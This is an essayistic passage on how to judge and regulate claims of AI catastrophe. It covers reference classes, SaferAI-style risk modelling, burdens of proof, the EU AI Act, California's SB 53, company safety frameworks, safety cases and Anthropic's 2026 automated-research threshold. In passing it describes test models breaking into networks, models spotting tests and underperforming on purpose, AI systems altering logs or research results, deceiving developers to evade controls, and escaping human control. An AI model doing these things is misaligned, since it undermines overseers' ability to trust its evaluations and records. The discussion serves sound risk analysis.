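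People with other kinds of experience know more about that step. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told CNN that making a deadly virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, pointed out that nuclear facilities have no direct connection to the public internet. Herbert Lin of Stanford University complained that very few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons. Scripps News carries all three remarks.

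Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone, replied that such obstacles are irrelevant. He fears an AI that doesn't need to take our nuclear weapons because it can build its own or invent something better. If he is right, a weapons engineer has seen these barriers tested only by people. But AI developers have no experience of such an AI either, so his reply weakens Xing's evidence without supporting Hubinger's estimate.

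Developers are also a self-selected group. Someone who thinks the danger negligible is unlikely to join a safety team, and someone who thinks it very high might refuse to work for an AI company or, like Hubinger's colleague, resign, so the estimates of those who remain could be too high or too low.

### Objections to putting a number on it

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. They saw no more rigour in the September 2026 wave of interest in AI doom than in 2024. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past drivers, but Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction has no suitable reference class. We could count new technologies, none of which has ended humanity, or species that met a more capable competitor,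 many of which died out. We could also count earlier predictions of human extinction, which have all been wrong, though we wouldn't be here to count them if one had been right. Depending on the class chosen, the estimated probability ranges from almost zero to more than half.

One reply is that every probability depends on a choice of reference class, as Hájek argued, and that governments can't avoid judging the danger by refusing to give a number, because doing nothing treats it as small. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a government has to justify costly restrictions to citizens who reasonably disagree, and that "an expert feels that it is 10%" is not a justification. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

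Their objection matters most for policies that impose a large burden, because those depend most on the size of the risk and are hardest to defend with a guess. Requiring developers to report break-ins by their models is a small burden and may be worthwhile whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. But a ten-year halt to development could be sensible at 10% and wasteful at 0.1%.

Other critics say that people who give such numbers confuse risk, where we know the odds, with uncertainty, where we can list the outcomes but have no basis for their probabilities. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921. People who treat probability as a degree of belief reply that they can always give a probability. This is true, but a single number doesn't show how firmly they hold that estimate.

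One urn of red and white balls is 10% red. Another is either 1% red or 19% red, and you think the two equally likely. Your chance of drawing a red ball is 10% from either urn. If you draw a red ball and put it back, the chance of drawing another from the same urn is still 10% for the first urn but about 18% for the second, because you are now 95% sure that it is 19% red. Similarly, two people can both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% and respond very differently to the news that test models broke into Hugging Face.

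Khlaaf objects on grounds of falsifiability. She told CNN that scientific claims must be open to being proved wrong by some possible observation, or they become like religious arguments. No single outcome can refute an estimate of 10%, or any other probability between 0% and 100%. A weather forecaster's probabilities can still be tested across hundreds of forecasts, but extinction is a single case.

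Her objection is stronger against the claim that a superintelligence would find some method we can't imagine. Defenders of that claim often compare it to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without predicting a single move. But the beginner is sure because grandmasters have beaten beginners many times under the same rules, and no such record exists for superintelligence. A superintelligence would also have to build the means to carry out its plan, whereas a grandmaster starts with a full set of pieces. The chess example shows that a forecast can be sound without details if other evidence supports it. A warning without such evidence needs to make some claims that people can check.

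### Breaking the claim into steps

In 2025, a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for counterexamples in nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. The team found that killing everyone would be very hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people, for example, would still leave about 800,000 alive. The team could not show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction in any of the three scenarios, but could not rule it out either.

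The team also identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of important physical systems, the ability to win people's help while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without people. Practitioners can say something useful about several of these. An engineer who maintains a power station, for example, knows how long it would run without staff. Dividing the problem this way gives people questions they can investigate, though it doesn't produce an overall probability, which nobody can determine.

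*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, describes a way to turn such steps into an estimate of harm. The researchers apply it mainly to cyberattacks. They choose a kind of attacker, target and method, then estimate how many such attackers there are, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. They do this first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then for attackers who have it.

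Here is how it might work for ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. All the figures are invented:

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 40 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of then reaching the important files | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking them before anyone notices | 40% | 50% |
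| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $120 million | $576 million |

AI at most doubles any one input, but the expected damage rises almost fivefold because the increases multiply. Defenders can also use the model to decide where to act. If better monitoring cut the chance that attackers lock the files unnoticed from 50% to 10%, the expected damage with AI would fall to about $115 million, slightly less than without AI.

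Practitioners supply much of the left-hand column. Incident responders know roughly how often groups attack, security testers know how often they get into networks, and insurers know what an attack costs. The right-hand column is harder to fill in because it describes attacks with AI models that may be new or unreleased. Murray and colleagues therefore look for measurable indicators, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and ask experts how each score would change each input. The experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons, and estimate again. Security testers' knowledge of which stages slow attackers down helps here, but predicting real crime from a test score still takes judgement.

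Each expert gives a most likely value and a range for every input. A computer then picks a value at random from each range, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. If damage exceeds $1 billion a year in 8% of the runs, the estimated chance of damage that high is 8%. Unlike a bare estimate of 10%, this result can be checked within a few years. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers can look for the input they got wrong.

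The method shares a weakness with the reactor studies of the 1970s, which multiplied probabilities that were not independent. If the true value of each of the six inputs is 1.5 times what the experts believe, the damage is about eleven times their estimate. A simulation that picks the six values separately will rarely pick all of them that high, so it will make this outcome look much less likely than it is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) criticises published attempts to quantify AI risk for overlooking such dependencies.

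Murray and colleagues also mean the method to cover biological weapons and loss of control over AI, but those models would have much less in the left-hand column. For example, nobody has a yearly count of attempts by AI systems to escape human control and the damage that followed. The models could also leave out paths to catastrophe, the problem that made the 1975 event trees useless for Three Mile Island. Jackson, Raman and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that reactor and aerospace engineers can list most of the ways their systems fail, whereas nobody can do this for general-purpose AI because it works in open-ended settings.

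*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on past events sees only the first group. The paper proposes that teams of writers keep inventing detailed disasters, which would move cases from the third group into the second. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each disaster is and what it would cost.

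In the simplest insurance model, the expected yearly loss is the number of disasters per year multiplied by the average loss from each. Suppose AI accidents of a familiar kind cost $2 billion each and happen every two years, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Scenario writers then describe an accident that has never happened, and underwriters judge that it would cost $300 billion and happen once a century. That adds $3 billion a year, so an estimate based only on past events would include a quarter of the $4 billion total, and even that total leaves out disasters nobody has imagined.

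Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently. This matters because adding details to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. If a story depends on ten independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. An underwriter who did not help write the story may notice this more easily, so the process can reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

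Carpenter and colleagues model this on an exercise that the US Treasury sets for insurers. In one version, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing to the northeast, and each insurer has to calculate its losses. Insurers can do this for an attack that has never happened because they know which buildings and workers they cover. But the Treasury specifies the attack and asks only about the losses. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask how likely the disaster is, and records of past claims help underwriters much less with that.

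## What evidence should AI catastrophe claims have to meet?

An insurer can refuse to cover a disaster if it can't judge the likelihood, but governments and AI companies have to act on some view of the danger, so they need a standard for how much evidence a warning must have. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* proposed one in response to Amodei's September essay, using a maxim that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous.

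During the Second World War, physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air, and they kept working on the question until the evidence could support a decision. The article argues that people who build AI should show the same discipline, because most of the public can't check their claims and has to trust them.

### What makes a claim extraordinary

An extraordinary claim has a low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence has a high likelihood ratio. Someone who gives a claim a one in 1,000 chance needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 before she should consider the claim as likely as not. If she had started at one in ten, a ratio of nine would be enough.

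This arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't help anyone choose the prior. People who class Amodei's botnet with past predictions of technological doom will start with a low prior, while those who class it with earlier botnets, several of which disrupted large parts of the internet, will start with a much higher one. Two people who disagree about whether the claim is extraordinary may just have chosen different reference classes.

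The evidence required also depends on how strong the claim is. Suppose someone initially gives a takeover of the internet a 1% chance. She needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100 to raise that to 50%, but only about five to raise it to 5%. Amodei wrote that a swarm could soon be capable of a takeover. This is a claim about ability, which researchers can test before a botnet appears.

Extraordinary evidence doesn't have to be one dramatic discovery either. It can build up from several modest findings, provided they are independent.

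### Who has to show what

The burning-atmosphere story supports a different rule from the one the article draws from it. Edward Teller proposed a mechanism by which air could burn but had no evidence that it would. The people who wanted to set off the bomb then took on the work of showing that the mechanism would fail. If they had demanded extraordinary evidence from Teller, he could not have supplied any, and they could have gone ahead without a calculation.

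Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing enough evidence to make a question worth deciding from the later burden of persuading the court, which may fall on a different party. Teller met the first burden by naming a physical process that others could calculate, and the bomb project then accepted the burden of persuasion.

The second burden is heavy because a claim of safety can be extraordinary too. Suppose people would give a new kind of AI system a 1% chance of causing a disaster before seeing any tests, and its developer puts the chance at one in a million. To persuade them, the developer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. Someone warning of disaster would need a ratio of about 100 to persuade the same people that disaster is as likely as not.

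One practical reason to give the developer this job is that it has the models, the test results and the records of use. Another is that it profits from a release whose risks fall mostly on other people. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show that new drugs are safe before selling them. The objection is that nobody can prove a negative, so anyone with a vivid imagination could delay any release. Greg Notch's complaint about plots that never explain how they would happen is a fair reply to a warner who has not met the first burden, but a developer still has to answer a warner who has met it.

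On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to put much of the second burden on companies like his own. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists five proposed rules. Developers would have to assess the risks of training models, using them internally, and releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests with the same access as employees. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones, and the authorities could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed every rule, so a developer that passed a weak test would still have a reason to keep looking for risks.

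### Believing a warning and acting on it

Police officers can search a house on much less evidence than a jury needs to send its owner to prison, because a mistaken search does less harm. The evidence needed to justify a precaution against catastrophe likewise depends on how much harm a mistaken precaution would do. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss from the disaster multiplied by the disaster's probability and by the share of the risk that the precaution removes.

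Suppose that a botnet like Amodei's would do $300 billion of damage, which is within the range he gave, and consider three precautions with invented costs and effects:

| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it if the chance of the botnet is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report every break-in by a model | $100 million | 5% | 0.7% |
| Internet providers find and clean infected devices | $2 billion | 30% | 2.2% |
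| Developers stop training larger models for six months | $100 billion | 50% | 67% |

Someone who gives the warning only a 5% chance of coming true should still pay for the first two precautions but, on these figures, reject the third. If Amodei's critics persuaded her to lower her estimate to 1%, she would keep only the reporting rule. A defender and an AI developer can therefore agree on some precautions even if they give very different probabilities. The table counts only the damage from one botnet, so it undervalues a halt if a halt would also reduce other risks.

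Developers can make smaller bets of the same kind. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Amodei denied that a security incident was the reason. Anthropic could justify the delay if it expected the extra work to reduce the risk enough, even if it did not believe that the model would cause a disaster.

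### When the loss is extinction

Comparing costs with benefits can become unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. Homeland Security News Wire objects that almost any cost looks tolerable once the calculation includes human extinction. American regulators value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, eight billion deaths are a loss of $80 quadrillion, so removing a one in a million chance of extinction would be worth $80 billion. Counting future generations would raise the figure much further. Nobody can tell whether a risk like this is one in a million or one in a billion, yet the justified spending differs a thousandfold.

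The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger offers Blaise Pascal a fantastic reward for his wallet, and raises the offer each time Pascal says he doesn't believe it. If Pascal's doubt doesn't grow as fast as the promises, he has to hand over the wallet.

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a mugger promises Pascal so much money later that handing over his wallet now seems worthwhile, even though he doubts he will be paid. One reply is that Pascal's doubt should grow with the promised sum. The mugger can add a zero whether or not he can pay, so a larger number is no evidence that he can. Likewise, a warning of extinction shouldn't get more credence than a warning of a serious accident just because extinction is worse. It usually deserves less, since many more things have to go wrong.

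Another reply is that precautions can also have extreme consequences. Anthropic argues in its safety policy that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. A halt could also delay medicines that would protect people in a pandemic. A precaution that removes a one in a million chance of extinction but adds another of the same size does not reduce the overall risk, and people can seldom tell which of two such tiny probabilities is larger.

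These replies work against invented tiny probabilities, but less well against the estimates people actually give for AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of worried and unworried forecasters, even the unworried group's median was 0.12% by 2100, far above one in a million. If that figure were reliable, acting on it would require no exotic reasoning, since engineers routinely design dams for floods with a yearly chance of about one in 1,000 or less. The main difficulty is that little evidence supports the figure. It also helps to check which precautions pass when extinction is left out of the calculation, as the first two in the table do at a 5% chance of the botnet.

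### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Over 100 experts helped to produce the report, which recommends no particular policy.

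Whether a government can safely wait for clear signs of a threat depends on how long before the damage those signs would appear and how long it would take to respond, both of which it can try to estimate. If signs of a dangerous botnet would appear three months before the damage, and internet providers need a year to prepare, waiting for the signs would leave too little time. If providers could respond in two weeks, waiting would add little risk and would avoid spending on a threat that might never come. Work that shortens the response time is therefore useful even to people who doubt the warning.

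Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The later trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to novices, but it was too small to show that the companies were wrong to be careful, and extra safeguards do much less harm than an epidemic would. Still, the trial suggests that developers should revisit such decisions when better evidence arrives, and loosen a safeguard if the reason for it has gone.

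After California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that lawmakers didn't have to wait for observed harm and could also rely on modelling, simulation and adversarial testing if the methods were sound. Its example was that people could reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. This is true of the weapon's blast, which follows from well-tested physics, but there is no comparable theory for predicting what an AI swarm would do, so those predictions depend much more on the tests.

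Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should rest on evidence and help produce it. They favoured testing before release, monitoring for harm afterwards, more disclosure by companies, and legal protection for outside researchers who look for faults. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned the same year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence.

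The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and his co-authors also wanted governments to begin by making it easier to find and study risks, and he and Bommasani both helped write the international report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for leading developers to generate evidence through reporting. A reporting rule imposes little burden and is useful whichever side is right. But information doesn't stop a disaster by itself, so governments also need to decide in advance what they would do if the reports showed serious risks.

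More evidence won't help with every problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates questions on which scientists have no consensus from cases where companies haven't applied what people already agree on. For example, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and they can't blame the evidence dilemma for that.

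### What the law asks of developers

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice published in 2025. Signatories estimate how likely and severe each harm is, in numbers or in words, and compare the result with limits they set beforehand. If the risk is not acceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead. Developers bear the burden of proof, but they also choose what counts as acceptable.

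The code gives experience with earlier models a formal role. A developer can skip some steps, including outside evaluation of a particular risk, if it shows that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The developer must know the reference model well, have found no new way for the new model to cause the harm, and show that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests of dangerous ability.

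This resembles a claim that a device is "proven in use", but is harder to support because the reference model may have been in use for only a few months. The comparison works best for small updates. New abilities, a newly discovered route to harm or a serious incident with the reference model should each end the exemption.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law covers foreseeable risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, even if nothing like it has happened before. But no official decides whether the developer's argument is good enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million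 for violating its own framework, but that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

SB 53 draws on operating experience by requiring developers to report incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow, covering deaths or injuries from model theft or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has already come about, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Developers would often not have to report that a model had broken into another company's network if nobody was hurt. Nuclear regulators would have learned little if operators had been required to report a stuck valve only when it injured someone. Reports of such break-ins would let analysts in California look for precursors, as Minarick and Kukielka did with reactor faults.

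### Company thresholds and causal pathways

AI companies' published frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Anthropic explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it wrote its policy for risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. Safeguards triggered by a record of past harm would come too late for such risks.

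Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons. A developer whose model reaches it "should make a strong argument" that the model's users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company does promise some protections against these weapons regardless of what its competitors do, namely filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who has access, and security measures.

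Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve companies with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18% across 65 criteria, and the highest, Anthropic, scored 34% for an earlier version of its policy. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure written promises, so a company might behave better or worse than its score suggests.

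Every company assessed scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. If a company has never said whether it would tolerate a one in 1,000 chance of disaster or one in a million, no test result can show that a model is too dangerous by the company's own standard. Most companies also scored close to zero for looking for risks nobody had identified before.

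Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) sets a stricter standard for warnings. Under it, Meta would plan for a catastrophic outcome only if someone could identify a causal pathway to it and describe at least one scenario along that pathway that Meta could simulate. People must also be unable to bring about the outcome with existing tools. This is the first burden of proof written into company policy, and it would exclude a warning that AI might destroy humanity in some way nobody can imagine.

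Practitioners can test a warning that describes a specific pathway to catastrophe. Network defenders, for example, can say whether a simulated attack would get past real monitoring, and if the simulated attack failed, that would count against the warning. But a rule that requires a known pathway can't cover one nobody has thought of, just as the 1975 reactor study did not cover the accident at Three Mile Island. A company that adopts this rule therefore also needs people who search for unknown pathways and study strange incidents that fit no existing scenario.

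### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't run a cyberattack without help, and cite as evidence the model's failures on a set of hacking tasks. The argument would have to explain why a model that fails those tasks would also fail against a real company.

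When a developer sets out the steps of its argument, a critic can challenge the weakest one. Suppose that a model capable of the attack would fail the tests by chance only 5% of the time, while an incapable model would always fail. A failure favours the developer's claim that its model is incapable by 20 to one. But Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use. If there is a 30% chance that a capable model would recognise the test and do badly on purpose, it would fail about a third of the time, and the ratio would drop to about three to one. The developer can partly restore its case by showing that its model doesn't recognise the tests, or by arguing that its safeguards would hold even if the model were capable.

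Lee and colleagues list operating records as one of seven families of evidence. They think AI is harder to cover with evidence than aircraft or reactors because developers discover a model's abilities after training it instead of designing them. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may also change the model without telling the company. The company's records of months of safe use may then describe a system that no longer exists. A safety case should therefore state which changes would invalidate it, such as a new model version or access to new tools.

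Records can also become unreliable if the system they describe can alter them. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence when AI systems do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the results. Those standards include careful analysis of how much of the key evidence could be suspect. Unlike a dam keeper with a gauge book, an operator who relies on logs that an AI system can edit has to consider whether the system has changed them, and should want a separate copy that it can't reach.

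### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic applied one of its thresholds to something that had not yet happened. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring all the other dangers closer. One way to reach it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes in large part from automated research. The policy gives the example of a normal year that brings a ninefold improvement. At double the pace, one year would bring two normal years of progress, or an 81-fold improvement.

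On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic explained that it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. In a document published a day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing is about where the research is heading, not about that single model.

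METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the assessment's estimate that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of two lies well inside that interval, so the data could not show whether Anthropic was above or below it.

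METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against that view. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had been crossed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

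People who work every day with Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. They may be right about their own tasks, but research also has to wait for experiments and computing power, and the policy warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. An outsider who took the twelvefold figure as a measure of progress would overestimate it about sixfold. Some outside observers had instead underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

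The case for counting expectations is that measurements arrive late. Suppose the pace of progress doubled on 1 January. In July, the average over the previous twelve months would be only 1.5 times the old pace. It would not reach twice the old pace until the following January, when the company would already have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing of 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

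The case against giving weight to Anthropic's expectation is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, including forecasts for future models, because Anthropic had redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger.

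The announcement is also a weaker claim than it may seem. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and the threshold was designed as an early warning. Meeting it commits Anthropic to measures such as recording all critical AI development work, searching the records for signs of trouble, and trying unconventional ways to protect its models from theft. These measures are far less burdensome than a halt, so a forecast too weak to justify a halt can still justify them.

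The same forecast would deserve much less trust if Anthropic used it to relax a safeguard. If the company wrongly expects acceleration, it wastes some effort on security and monitoring, but it may discover that it was wrong to expect safety only after the harm has happened. A standard can therefore reasonably accept a forecast as grounds for caution while requiring observations before a safeguard is relaxed.

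Anthropic could make its expectation testable without revealing how its research works. It could publish a figure and a date, such as an 80% chance that METR will measure a pace of at least 2.5 times the old one by June 2027. If METR measured only 1.5 times, outsiders would have reason to doubt the company's next forecast, and Anthropic would have reason to reconsider whether it had met the threshold.
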